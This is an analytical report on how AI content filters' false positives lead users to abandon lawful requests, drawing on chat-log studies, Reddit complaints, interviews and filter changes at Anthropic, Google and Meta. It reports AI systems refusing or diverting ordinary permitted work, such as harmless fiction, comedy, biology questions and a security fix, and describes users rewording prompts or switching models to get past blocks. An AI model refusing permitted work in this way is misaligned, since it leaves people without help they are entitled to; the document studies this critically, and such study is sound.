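
RAW counts a user as lost if they don't send another message in the same chat, but they may have opened a new one. Kireyev gives an example from WildChat in which the same user sent the same prompt twice within a month. The model refused it once and answered it once, and the user left the refused chat without sending another message. If the refusal came first, this user tried again and got an answer, but the study still counts them as lost. Such repeats were common, with about four fifths of the closely matched pairs in the three largest WildChat samples coming from the same internet address.

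A user can also give up on a request without leaving the chat. A satirist who abandons the pothole speech and asks for a birthday toast in the same chat counts as a user who stayed. About 10% of written follow-ups after a refusal moved to a new topic, compared with 8% after an answer. The difference is small, and even a large one would not show whether those users avoided the subject in their next chat.

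Kireyev did not check whether the refusals were mistakes. The estimates average over all requests with a risk score above 0.01, which range from a gangster's speech to requests that any company would refuse. People with harmless requests might react more strongly, as the satisfaction ratings in Zheng and colleagues' experiment suggest, but RAW does not test this.

The method also works worst for the strictest models, because it needs prompts that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. Kireyev had to exclude Llama-2-13b-chat, which refused 68% of its risky prompts, many of them so predictably that there were few similar answered chats to compare. A separate filter that always blocks the same prompt would leave no answered chats to compare, even though users have the most reason to stop asking when a block is almost certain.

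There is little evidence on longer-term effects. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals. Respondents saw examples of refusals and rated how each would affect the user, from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average rating was 3.5 for the first few hours and 4.1 for the following days, weeks or months, so respondents expected a refusal to be slightly harmful at first and roughly neutral later.

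These were a small group's predictions about other people's well-being, not about whether those people would ask again. A refusal that sends someone to a therapist may also help them in a way that a refusal to write satire cannot. In interviews, Tang and colleagues found that users form expectations before their first refusal and that the effects of a refusal can continue after the chat ends, so a study that stops at the third message would miss both.

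Kireyev also cites a 2020 study of a banking chatbot by Chi-Hsun Li and colleagues, in which about 45% of long-term departures followed a single failed exchange and 90% followed three or fewer. This suggests that a few failures can be enough to drive users away, but the figures cover only people who left, so they do not show how many others had the same failures and stayed. The bank's customers could also call a branch, which made it easier to give up on the chatbot and still complete the task.

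RAW would also miss a satirist who gave up on political humor last month and now asks only for birthday toasts, because the study leaves out prompts like these, whose risk scores are near zero.

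## What users say they stopped asking for

Several users have said that they dropped an idea or a whole subject because they expected an AI product to block it. Kireyev's logs end when the chat does, so they can't show whether someone avoided a subject later. Most of the users' accounts come from complaint threads or small interview studies, and none of the studies measures how many other users have done the same.

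### Complaints on Reddit

In October 2024, Gao and colleagues searched seven Reddit forums, each devoted to an AI tool, for words such as "censor", "warn" and "filter", and found 5,185 posts. They kept the 1,123 that gave an opinion on moderation or described how it affected creative work such as fiction and art. They then analyzed a random sample of 130 of these posts, along with their 3,839 comments.

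The posts covered six tools. Users complained about false positives in five of them, and in all six they complained that moderation ignored context, such as the fact that a fight was part of a fantasy story. These are counts of tools, not users, and the sample included only one post from the Perplexity forum. Many blocked requests were mundane. One Gemini user asked for a picture of a mother and child and got an image only after removing the child from the request. A Midjourney user blamed the word "cutting" when the tool rejected a request for a kitchen with a cutting board.

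The most direct report of self-censorship comes from the former DALL-E user who would think of something to try, fear another arbitrary warning and drop the idea. The user still had ideas, so boredom doesn't explain why they stopped asking, and the phrase "I just find myself" suggests that this happened more than once. The earlier warnings had changed what the user expected from requests they hadn't yet submitted.

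The user feared the warnings as well as the loss of a picture. This fear is closer to Schauer's account, in which people avoid a penalty, than to Penney's, because the user doesn't mention shame or what other people ask for.

The account doesn't include the prompts or indicate whether the user made the pictures some other way. Gao and colleagues changed some words in their quotations to protect people's privacy, so a single word such as "afraid" is weak evidence. They quote one account of this kind and don't say how many similar ones they found.

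Other users welcomed the moderation. Gao and colleagues found users who were satisfied with it in three of the six tools, mostly because the filters stopped malicious requests. One commenter was glad that ChatGPT would not make fake pornographic images, which could be used as false evidence of adultery. Another said that ChatGPT always quit on friends who kept trying to break it but allowed 95% of the commenter's own attempts. These users don't necessarily disagree with those who complained, since someone can approve of these blocks and still object when a filter rejects a harmless request about a kitchen.

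### Banned words, warnings and missing appeals

Users who don't know why a filter blocked them work out their own explanations, which researchers call folk theories. In many of the Reddit posts, users said that image generators reject any prompt containing a banned word, though none of the services had published a list of such words. In *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms*, Shen, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) analyzed 254 comments on 41 videos and found the same belief among users of Sora, OpenAI's app for making and sharing videos.

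Some evidence supports the theory. In *Un-Straightening Generative AI*, Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues (2025) gave 13 queer artists in the United States access to GPT-4 and DALL-E 3 for five weeks and logged their prompts. DALL-E rejected "cop" and "police" from one artist but accepted "police officer". Another artist noticed that the same prompt could pass once and fail the next time, and a third suggested that the system was checking the finished picture, not the prompt. It may have been checking both, as many products do.

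How much users give up depends partly on why they think a prompt was rejected. Someone who blames a single word can replace it and keep the idea. But one DALL-E user believed that each rejected prompt counted toward "a hidden 'ban' counter". A person who believes this has a reason to avoid any prompt that might be rejected, and can't safely test whether the belief is true. The fear has some basis, because Gao and colleagues read the policies of 14 tools and found that five tie account restrictions to problematic content and three mention issuing warnings.

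An appeal could correct a mistaken belief, but users described appeals as slow or absent. One person whose account OpenAI had closed over DALL-E prompts waited five months to get it back. A Midjourney user who had run into many false positives didn't contact support because it "takes time and effort every time". Sora users complained that there was no appeal process. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, found that users of the companion app Replika often could not reach the company.

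If nobody corrects a wrong block, the user may reasonably conclude that such requests aren't allowed. A working appeals process could plausibly lead users to make some of these requests again, but none of these studies compares users who could appeal with users who could not.

### What comedians and artists could not pursue

For *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, Mirowski and colleagues recruited 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work, from performers at the 2023 Edinburgh Festival Fringe and from their own network. They paid each comedian £300 for a three-hour workshop. The comedians spent about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard and then discussed the experience in groups.

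Several comedians objected that the chatbot took over the job of making their material acceptable, which they wanted to do themselves. A comedian often begins with a joke that is crude or unfair and revises it until an audience will accept it. One said that AI models start making material acceptable "before you have a chance to explore". Another pointed out that writers moderate themselves and would not use the bad parts.

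A comedian's crude first draft might break the company's policy, in which case blocking it isn't a false positive. But the finished joke might have been harmless, and without the draft the comedian may never write it. Testing the filter only on finished jokes would not detect this loss.

The comedians also named themes they could not pursue with the chatbots. Four mentioned sexually suggestive material and three mentioned offensive jokes. One mentioned dark humor and said the chatbot seemed to take dark material as a sign of suicidal intent and "just stopped giving me anything". One comedian asked for a monologue about Asian women and got a statement about respect and inclusion, while another got a monologue from the perspective of a white man without difficulty. A third could not use "white supremacy" or "terrorist" and had to find other ways to say the same thing.

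These complaints are weak evidence of how common the problem is, because the researchers expected complaints of censorship before they began and asked about moderation in the discussions. Many of the comedians also found the chatbots' writing bland, which gave them another reason to stop asking for jokes. On average, the comedians rated the tools' support for creative work at 54.6 out of 100, which the researchers call mediocre. Someone who stops asking a chatbot for dark jokes may have decided that it isn't funny, and can still write them without it.

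Taylor and colleagues recruited artists through social media and personal contacts. One of them, who makes homoerotic art, seems to have given up on using the two models for that genre. After weeks of refusals and evasive answers, he concluded in the fourth week that GPT-4 "is made for work" and decided to stop fighting it. He instead used the models to produce a pitch for an imaginary queer technology start-up, with slides on branding and business operations.

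Although the researchers had both the artist's explanation and a record of his requests, the filters may not fully explain the change. That week's assignment asked the artists to imagine alternatives to existing AI, which could have suggested a start-up. He also tried to discuss sex and kink in the pitch, so he changed the genre more than the subject. And the companies may have meant to forbid erotic material, in which case a more accurate filter would not have helped him.

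The other artists mostly persisted. DALL-E rejected 401 of the group's 2,092 prompts, or 19%. Of the attempts, 1,499 used a prompt that appeared more than once. Most of the artists seemed more interested in testing or breaking the models than in making art with them, so ordinary users would probably get fewer rejections and give up sooner.

For *The Fragility of AI Companionship*, Zhang and Xie (2026) interviewed 25 people who had formed close relationships with chatbots, recruiting them mainly on the Chinese social network RedNote. One participant, discussing restrictions on sexual chat, gave the clearest statement about dropping a whole subject: "After I figured out the criteria, I just avoided those topics altogether." This user kept using the product. As with the artist, the restriction may have been deliberate.

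Another of their participants stopped asking a chatbot whether to quit his job because it never understood his concerns. No filter was involved. People also drop subjects when the answers are bad, so a researcher who sees a subject disappear from someone's chats still needs to find out why.

Most of these accounts describe products from 2023 and 2024, but filters still block harmless creative requests. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which assesses AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that Claude Fable 5 blocked four creative prompts in its tests as prohibited "cyber content".

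### Fear of a block and fear of exposure

People also withhold requests for reasons unrelated to false positives. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. All were assigned female at birth, and 14 identified as women. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and selected them from 201 eligible people to get a mix of ages, chatbots and levels of concern about privacy. Half lived in states that ban abortion and half in states where it is legal.

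Some participants expected censorship. One wondered whether ChatGPT was "not allowed to say certain things in different states", such as how to induce an abortion. Others thought chatbots would avoid questions about abortion even where it is legal. A participant in Ohio expected an unhelpful answer because, she said, chatbots usually tell people to see a healthcare provider. She still asked one about her symptoms during an abortion at home.

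Fear of exposure had a clearer effect. A participant in Tennessee wanted to ask Microsoft's Copilot about miscarriage but held back because she "didn't want to share that". Her question was lawful and she never sent it, so it is as clear an example of an unattempted request as the DALL-E user's ideas. But she was worried about revealing something personal, so a filter with no false positives would not have changed her mind.

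The same fear kept some participants from asking about abortion. Six of the nine participants in states with bans gave legal risk as their main reason for not asking a chatbot about it, and only two had asked or said they would. In the other states, five would ask and four would not, because they feared legal consequences or preferred more reliable sources. In this group, privacy concerns seem to have deterred more people than censorship did, though the interviews were mainly about privacy, so they would have drawn out more of those concerns.

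The two fears can also overlap. Nine participants worried about government surveillance of sensitive conversations, including that a chatbot might flag someone because of a keyword or location. Someone who believes this would find an automated check threatening even when it lets the question through. Raising the threshold for blocking would not reassure them unless they believed that nobody would see the flag.

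Concern about privacy doesn't always discourage people from asking a chatbot. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people, some participants were reluctant to reveal their identity to a chatbot, while others felt that a chatbot was more private than a person. Survey researchers would need to ask separately about blocks, warnings, privacy and the quality of the answers, because asking only whether people had avoided a subject with a chatbot would mix these motives together.

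### How common it is, and who is missing

None of these studies gives the share of users who have stopped trying a task because they expect a block. Research on related questions doesn't fill the gap:

- *Beyond Compliance* (2026) recorded how 22 creative writers reacted to refusals of harmless requests. The researchers had designed the refusals to make the writers think about how much they relied on AI.
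- *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) surveyed people in the UK and asked whether they had tried to get an answer despite a refusal, which identifies the people who persist.
- Campbell and colleagues knew of no earlier systematic study of how refusals affect legitimate security work, and their own study counted refusals, not abandoned tasks.

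None of this work set out to study journalists, teachers or biologists.

Even a reliable rate would not show how much work went undone. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer says Claude found a security flaw in their own product, but a safeguard then stopped the repair. Applying for an exemption would have meant sending an identity document and waiting several days, so the engineer fixed the flaw with another company's model. A survey would have to cover what people did next as well as what they stopped asking for.

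The accounts show that some people hold back requests because they expect a block, and include those people's reasons in their own words. But people can be wrong about their own motives, and someone complaining on a forum may describe a request as more harmless than it was. The samples also leave out many of the people most relevant to the question.

| Study | Whose experience it includes | Whose it leaves out |
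|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | People who posted about moderation on Reddit | People who gave up without posting |
| Shen and colleagues | People who commented on Sora videos | People who only watched or had left |
| *A Robot Walks into a Bar* | Comedians who were using AI | Comedians who had rejected it |
| Kaleva and colleagues | People who had asked a chatbot about reproductive health | People who had decided never to ask |

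These gaps could make silence look much rarer than it is. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1,100 people, of whom 1,000 carry on and 100 give up. If one in ten of those who carry on complains online, but only one in a hundred of those who give up does, a researcher will find 100 complaints from the first group and one from the second. About 9% of the blocked users gave up, but they wrote only 1% of the complaints. These numbers are invented, and the bias could run the other way if people who give up are more likely to post about it. A researcher can't tell which is true without reaching people who never posted.

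## What happened when companies changed their filters, and who left for unfiltered tools

When a company changes its filter, the change reaches users who never complained as well as those who did, so researchers can compare what people asked for before and after without relying on forum posts. Anthropic, Google and Meta have all changed their filters since the start of 2025. The published evidence covers block rates, store ratings, complaints and error counts, but not the number of requests that people stopped making or resumed.

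### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, as the most capable model it had made generally available. Its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competitor). When a classifier fired in one of Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the answer, and the app notified the user of the switch. Anthropic said it had deliberately made the classifiers cautious and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It diverted most biology and chemistry requests, whether or not they were harmless.

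Even so, a fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers got much higher figures, which *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* collected:

| Who measured | What they counted | Share refused or diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Users' sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in its Intelligence Index, a set of ten tests | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks that an AI agent carries out | About 35% |
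| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

The figures are compatible because most people use the model for things other than biology. If 3% of sessions include a biology question and the filter diverts all of them, Anthropic's average would be 3%, but the rate for a teacher who asks about biology in every session would be 100%.

Vals AI's scores show how an average can hide this. It scored Fable 5 once with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and the model dropped from second place to 94th. Total traffic could be just as misleading, because Anthropic's overall usage might hardly change even if every biologist gave up on Fable 5.

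How much a blocked request affected a user also depended on how they accessed Fable 5. Developers who connected their own software to it got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback. People using Anthropic's apps got an answer from Opus 4.8, an older model that scored only slightly lower on the Intelligence Index. That answer was probably good enough for an everyday question about a blood test, so app users had less reason to stop asking than people who got no answer.

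After a fallback, the app stays on Opus until the user switches back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. If a question about a virus triggered the filter, Opus would also write the birthday toast the user asked for next, unless they switched back first. After they switch back, the filter may fire again because the flagged message is still in the chat, so the page suggests editing that message.

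A wrong block can also cost money. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, and says that charging for them disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge applies to biology but not to offensive cybersecurity. Anthropic says the categories it charges for had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. A biologist whose harmless request triggers the filter may still pay for the refusal and then pay separately for the answer from Opus. The sums are usually small, but charging people for harmless requests is a penalty of the kind Schauer had in mind.

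On August 7, Anthropic announced a narrower biology filter. It had rewritten the rules for what the classifier flags, described harmless uses in detail, and asked internal and outside experts for comments. It then retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught dangerous material. In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. The company expected far fewer fallbacks on questions about symptoms, lab results or school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Opus 5.

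The launch filter's blocks are hard to classify as either error or policy. Anthropic blocked almost all biology on purpose, but it had drawn the boundary wide as a safety margin, so it called the harmless requests it blocked false positives. The August update changed both the policy and the classifier, so if biology users came back afterwards, it would be hard to tell whether they were responding to clearer rules or to fewer mistakes.

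We don't know whether the people who had given up came back. Anthropic has published the fall in fallbacks but not how many biology questions people asked before or after the update. Suppose users sent 1,000 biology requests a week before the update and the filter diverted 950 of them. An 85% cut would leave about 143. If people who had given up heard about the change and the number of requests doubled, the filter would divert 285 at the same rate. The measured fall would then be 70%, so the update would look less successful because more users had come back.

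Anthropic may have avoided this by running the old and new classifiers on the same set of requests. Returning users then could not distort the 85%, but the figure would not cover them either. If the requests came from people who were still using Fable 5 for biology in July, the test would leave out everyone who had stopped.

Several other things changed that summer:

- Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 for a time after the launch and later restored it. Nobody could ask the model about biology, or anything else, while it was gone.
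- The company had planned to take Fable 5 out of its subscription plans on June 23 and charge for it separately until it had enough capacity. A student who stopped using it in late June might have been saving money.
- The fallback model for biology improved from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, so being diverted cost the user less.
- Anthropic opened a verification program that gives life scientists access to several models with looser safeguards. A biologist who joined it might disappear from Fable 5's figures without having given up anything.

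Anthropic could separate some of these causes, for example by comparing its own apps, which got the new filter on August 6, with several cloud providers that got it later. It could also check whether people had started choosing Opus for biology before any request was blocked. That would be displacement within one company, which an outside observer could not see.

### Disappearing answers in Google AI Studio

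Google AI Studio is a website where developers can try out Google's models, and some people used it to write stories. In the forum thread *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, users reported that its filter had changed around March 10 or 11, 2026. Previously, when the filter fired, the answer stopped but the text already generated stayed on the screen, so a writer could change a few words and carry on. After the change, the whole answer disappeared when the filter fired.

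One user posted an example of the old behavior, a fantasy battle that stopped mid-word. The user had asked the model to continue from there. Under the new system, they would have lost the entire scene.

This change would matter even if the filter blocked responses as often as before, because each block now removes more text. If the filter flags the last sentence of a 1,000-word response, the user now loses all of it, where before they would have kept nearly everything. Someone who weighs that risk would become more cautious, especially with long scenes, and might ask for shorter passages or leave out the fight at the end. The filter's block rate could then fall, and Google might take that as a sign that the new system worked.

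Users also believed that the filter had become stricter. One said it removed a scene in which a child and his mother ate ice cream in a café. Another said it blocked anger, fear, tears and hospital scenes, among other things, but could not supply an example of each. Some posted examples are less clear-cut. In one, a drunken superhero clings to a frightened 18-year-old he has just rescued, and the user admitted to being close to the line. Others complained that the safety settings, which are meant to adjust the filter, made little difference.

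Someone who appears to be on Google's staff replied that AI Studio is generally "not a creative writing platform" and that the filter seemed to be working as intended. This person had not seen the change and asked for a screen recording. Users objected that they could hardly record every session in case an answer vanished. One user did record sessions and used the recordings to work out which sentence had triggered the filter.

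That user had clearly not given up, and neither had another who wrote the blocked reply by hand so that the model could continue the story. Several others threatened to leave. One said they had used AI Studio every day before "abandoning it completely" and moving their projects to competitors. But they blamed "yet another update" without mentioning the filter, and posted just after someone else complained about a project that would not restore properly. Other posts in the thread blamed quota errors and the removal of Gemini 3.0, a model that many writers had preferred. Not every departure in the thread should therefore be counted as a reaction to false positives.

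### A rating that fell from 4.66 to 3.86

User ratings of the Gemini app, Google's chatbot for the general public, look like a better measurement. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) reports that Google tightened the app's filters in an update around August 26 without announcing the change. Users complained that the app blocked harmless fiction and even a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. According to the article, the app's rating in the Play Store, Google's Android app store, fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars "in the reviews that followed".

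It credits these figures to MWM, a company that analyzes app reviews. MWM's *Market intelligence* mostly describes its ratings as averages of reviews for a particular version of an app, which can change much faster than the rating in the store. ClickYourApp's *Google Gemini* lists a Play Store rating of 4.6 at the end of May, based on 35.8 million ratings. The figures almost certainly describe a much smaller group of recent reviewers, because lowering an average of 4.66 across that many ratings to 3.86 would have taken about ten million one-star ratings in the two weeks before the article appeared.

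The reviews may also come from a different store than the version blamed in the article, 1.2026.3370502 from August. TechDevNotes lists a March Android version whose number begins with 1.0, while MWM lists a June iPhone version whose number begins with 1.2026. The August version therefore looks like an iPhone release, which nobody could review in the Play Store.

The app's rating in Apple's store shows no collapse. ClickYourApp recorded a rating of 4.7 there in late May, from 1.78 million ratings, and AppFollow's *Google Gemini* recorded 4.7 in late September, from 2.27 million. If both counts cover the same country, the roughly 487,000 ratings added over the summer must have averaged at least 4.3, or the overall average would have fallen to 4.6. The average person who rated the app was satisfied with it, but the written reviews could still have become much angrier, because most of the people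 who rated it over the summer may have left only a star rating.

A drop of 0.8 stars in version reviews isn't unusual either. MWM's *Google Gemini v1.2026.2171801 Fuels User Backlash with Increased AI Hallucinations* reports that the app's rating fell almost as much, from 3.66 to 2.87, after an update in early June. MWM blamed false answers, the loss of image editing and a layout problem with Arabic text. In other reports, it links similar drops to a missing voice pack in the navigation app Waze and to stricter household rules at Netflix. MWM selects updates that caused a strong reaction, so its reports can't show how often an ordinary update causes such a drop.

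Users had other complaints about Gemini that August. *Is Google deliberately 'dumbing down' Gemini?* (Shapiro, 2026), published on August 6, almost three weeks before the update, described complaints about endless loops, forgotten context, answers in the wrong language and tighter usage limits. The AI Downside article also gets at least one date wrong. It dates the same user's report on the filters to August 9 in one place and to September 9 in another, which is the day after the article came out.

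The complaints about harmless fiction may well be accurate, and several users described the same thing independently. But the rating doesn't measure how many people the filter affected. Even an accurate rating, like forum complaints, would miss people who gave up without posting anything.

Usage totals have the opposite weakness, because they include everybody. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026) reports that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users. If a million people who used it for fiction had left, the total would have dropped by 0.1%, far less than a busy product gains or loses in a month for other reasons. If they had stopped using it for fiction but kept using it for email, the total would not have dropped at all.

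### Meta raises its threshold

Meta made the change that most resembles raising a filter's threshold. In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that Meta would require much higher confidence before its systems removed a post. It would act on less serious violations only after someone reported them. Kaplan wrote that Meta had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one or two in ten of these removals may have been mistakes.

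This is the share of removals that were wrong. The false-positive rate must have been far lower, because Meta removed less than 1% of what people posted.

In its integrity report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, an increase of roughly 30% to 50% from a low level. Meta attributed the rise in bullying to a surge of such posts in March, and the rise in violent content partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes.

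Companies rarely publish both kinds of error after changing a filter, and these results fit the expected tradeoff. But Meta also relaxed its rules on hateful conduct that January. Some insults that had been violations became permitted, so removing one would now count as a mistake, and leaving one up would no longer add to the abuse figures. A company can also halve its mistakes by removing half as much, without getting better at telling a joke from a threat.

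Neither figure measures whether people spoke more freely. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that users posted less in the week after Facebook deleted a comment, so fewer wrong deletions should have led to a little more posting. Meta would most need to hear from people who had avoided a subject for years, and many of them may not have known that the threshold had changed.

In *Make Meta Safe* (2025), the advocacy groups UltraViolet, GLAAD and All Out surveyed about 7,000 users of Meta's platforms, and 77% said they felt less safe expressing themselves freely after the policy change. The groups opposed the new policy, so people who disliked it were probably more likely to respond, and feeling less safe doesn't necessarily mean posting less. Still, the answers fit Jiménez-Durán's experiment, in which people who had received hateful replies spent more time on Twitter after someone reported the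 tweets.

This side effect matters less for a chatbot. A crude joke that Facebook leaves up may upset the person it is about, but in a private chat only the person who asked for the joke reads it. The comparison with Meta is closer for tools that make pictures and videos, because people often share the results.

### Who left, and why

Users can switch tools without leaving for good. The engineer who fixed a security flaw with a competitor's model after triggering Claude's safeguard moved only that task, and may have returned to Claude the next day.

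Posts from role-play communities, where people write interactive stories with an AI model that plays the other characters, describe both users leaving Gemini and users staying. *Urgent Feedback*, a post on a Google forum, complained that Gemini flagged legitimate literary descriptions as unsafe and said many creators were moving to DeepSeek or to open-source models. *Feedback*, by another role-play writer, told Google that tens of thousands of people were still using Gemini through tools such as SillyTavern, and asked for filters that handle fiction better. The first post gave no numbers, and the second gave no source for its figure. Both could be right, since a community can lose members and still be large.

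SillyTavern lets people connect to models from different companies, so leaving Gemini or returning to it can be as simple as choosing a model from a menu. These users should therefore react faster to a filter change than people who have their files and a subscription with one company. But they also lose the least when a model blocks them, so their reaction would be weak evidence of how someone with no alternative would respond.

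Sometimes a service chooses the model for its users. On August 6, 2026, the role-play service Fables replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Its *Patch Notes 26.04* (2026) said that the Gemini Pro models had been "underperforming lately after some changes from Google", and that Grok was more intelligent, better suited to role-play and slightly cheaper, at five credits a turn instead of six. The notes didn't say whether the changes involved filters. Google would have received fewer role-play requests, although Fables' users may have had no complaints about Gemini.

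Users' own explanations show the same mixture of reasons. In a later post in *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, one user listed automatic moderation among Gemini's problems in 2026, along with harsh usage limits and poor built-in instructions on the Gemini website. The link between restrictions and leaving seems clearer for romance chatbots. *Technically Love*, the study of Reddit posts about relationships with AI, found that users asked one another for alternatives after companies tightened their rules. But some of those rules deliberately banned sexual content, so the people who left had not necessarily been blocked by mistake.

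Four other motives are easy to confuse with a dislike of filters.

On October 9, 2026, Google withdrew its newer models from free and cheap plans. Free users could use only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, according to *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans* (Mehta, 2026). A novelist who left that month may have lost the model they liked, regardless of any change to the filter.

**Privacy.** Anthropic keeps all prompts and answers from Fable 5 for 30 days. This policy is the documented reason some testers did not send lawful requests. Some professional testers withheld their confidential questions, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations.

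Someone in the middle of a long story may want a model that will behave the same way next year, but companies can withdraw a model whenever they like, as Google did with Gemini 3.0 and Anthropic did for a time with Fable 5. Open-weight models give users more control, because anyone can download the numbers that make up the model and keep a copy.

Role-play writers also care about how well a model writes and how much of a long story it can process at once, so they may switch because a competitor has improved in these areas.

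The best usage data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 100 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of its traffic. Role-play made up slightly more than half of the tokens processed by open-weight models, and the paper suggested that looser content filters were part of the appeal.

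That explanation is plausible, but the data can't test it because they don't show whether these people had ever used a filtered model, let alone whether a false positive drove them away. Open-weight models are also often cheaper, which matters for role-play because the model has to process a long story again at every turn. This repeated processing also means that token counts exaggerate the number of people involved. One devoted player can use more tokens in an evening than hundreds of people who ask for a recipe. The data also leave out people who run a model on their own computer, where no company can see what they write. These people are among the most likely to have left because of filters or surveillance.

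Even a perfect count of people arriving at unfiltered tools would mix new demand with demand displaced from filtered ones. Someone may start writing dark fiction only after finding a tool that allows it. If so, the old filter had deterred them without blocking a request, but they would look like any other new customer in the data.

### What leaving costs

How many users stop making a request after it is filtered depends partly on how good the alternatives are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. For most satire and fiction, a model three months behind is good enough, so a frustrated writer loses little quality by switching. Among people who know that such models exist and how to use them, we should therefore expect more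 to switch than to stop asking.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models trail the leading models by six to seven months in security work (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). A network defender facing attackers with newer tools may not be able to accept that delay. Fable 5's safeguards still divert many security requests, and Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates even though the model can help with routine tasks. Defenders therefore run into the filter more often than novelists do and have more to lose by switching to unfiltered tools.

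Switching to an unfiltered tool has drawbacks that test scores don't measure. The largest open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer has, so most people use them through a company's servers, and that company may log their requests or add its own filter. Learning to set up a new tool also takes time, and someone who uses a chatbot twice a week may decide that getting a single limerick isn't worth the effort.

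Downloadable models don't necessarily refuse less, either. Kimi is Chinese, and Pan and Xu found that earlier Chinese models, including DeepSeek, refused questions about Chinese politics far more often than American ones did. A satirist who switches to such a model might finally get the pothole speech but be refused the same speech about an official in Beijing.

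## How to measure requests that are never made

A company can calculate its filter's false-positive rate correctly and still be misled by it, because the rate covers only the requests that people send. In a hypothetical example, users intend to make 100,000 lawful requests in a month. The filter wrongly blocks 20% of the 20,000 requests in a genre such as political satire and 1.25% of the other 80,000, for an overall rate of 5%. If users then stop making half of the satire requests because they expect a block, the measured rate falls to about 3.3%, even though the filter has not changed.

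| | Everyone asks | Half of the satire requests stop |
|---|---|---|
| Satire requests sent | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Satire requests wrongly blocked | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Other requests sent | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Other requests wrongly blocked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Measured false-positive rate | 5% | 3.3% |
| Intended requests blocked or never made | 5,000 | 13,000 |

The filter's measured error rate has fallen by a third while the number of lost requests has more than doubled, even though the filter has not changed. If every satirist stopped making requests, the measured rate would fall to 1.25% and the number of lost requests would rise to 21,000.

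A real improvement can be just as hard to see. Suppose the company halves the filter's error rate on satire, to 10%, and all the satirists come back. The filter now wrongly blocks 2,000 of 20,000 satire requests, as many as before. The measured rate barely moves, from 3.3% to 3%, although the loss has dropped from 13,000 requests to 3,000.

The general formula is

loss = (*N* − *A*) + *B* − *D*

- *N* is the number of lawful requests that users would make if they did not expect wrong blocks.
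- *A* is the number of lawful requests they do make.
- *B* is the number of those that the filter wrongly blocks.
- *D* is the number of unmade or blocked requests that users complete with another tool.

In the example, the loss is (100,000 − 90,000) + 3,000 − 0, or 13,000 requests. If users took 4,000 of those requests to another chatbot, the loss would be 9,000. Several attempts at the same speech should count as one request, and a blocked prompt should not count in *B* if the user rewords it and gets what they wanted.

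A company's records contain *A*, and reviewers can estimate *B* by checking a sample of blocks. *N* and *D* have to be estimated in other ways. Researchers could use any of seven designs, most of which estimate only part of the loss.

| Design | Data needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Topic counts before and after a filter change | Requests per topic and the date of the change | Without the change, the affected topic would have followed the same trend as an unaffected one |
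| Users just above and below the threshold | Filter scores and each user's later requests | Only the chance of a block changes sharply at the threshold |
| Random thresholds for low-risk requests | Two groups of users, assigned by chance and followed for months | The groups do not influence each other |
| RAW, Kireyev's method | Chat logs, refusal labels and risk scores | No hidden factor affects both the refusal and what the user does next |
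| Survey | Answers from a representative sample that includes former users | People remember what they did not ask, and why |
| Panel across tools | Volunteers' activity in every tool they use | Volunteers behave like other users, even while researchers observe them |
| Deleted drafts | A signal whenever someone types a request and does not send it | Extra deletions reflect expected blocks |

### What a company could learn from its own logs

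When a company loosens a filter, it can count requests before and after the change, both on the affected topic and on a topic the change did not affect. Suppose satire requests rise from 50 to 65 per 1,000 active users, while recipe requests rise from 200 to 220. Recipe requests grew by 10%, so satire requests would probably have reached 55 anyway, and the other 10 are the estimated effect of the change.

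Counting each topic's requests per user works better here than measuring its share of all requests. In the opening example, satire's share falls from 20% to 11%, so the share of everything else rises from 80% to 89% even though nobody asked for more of it.

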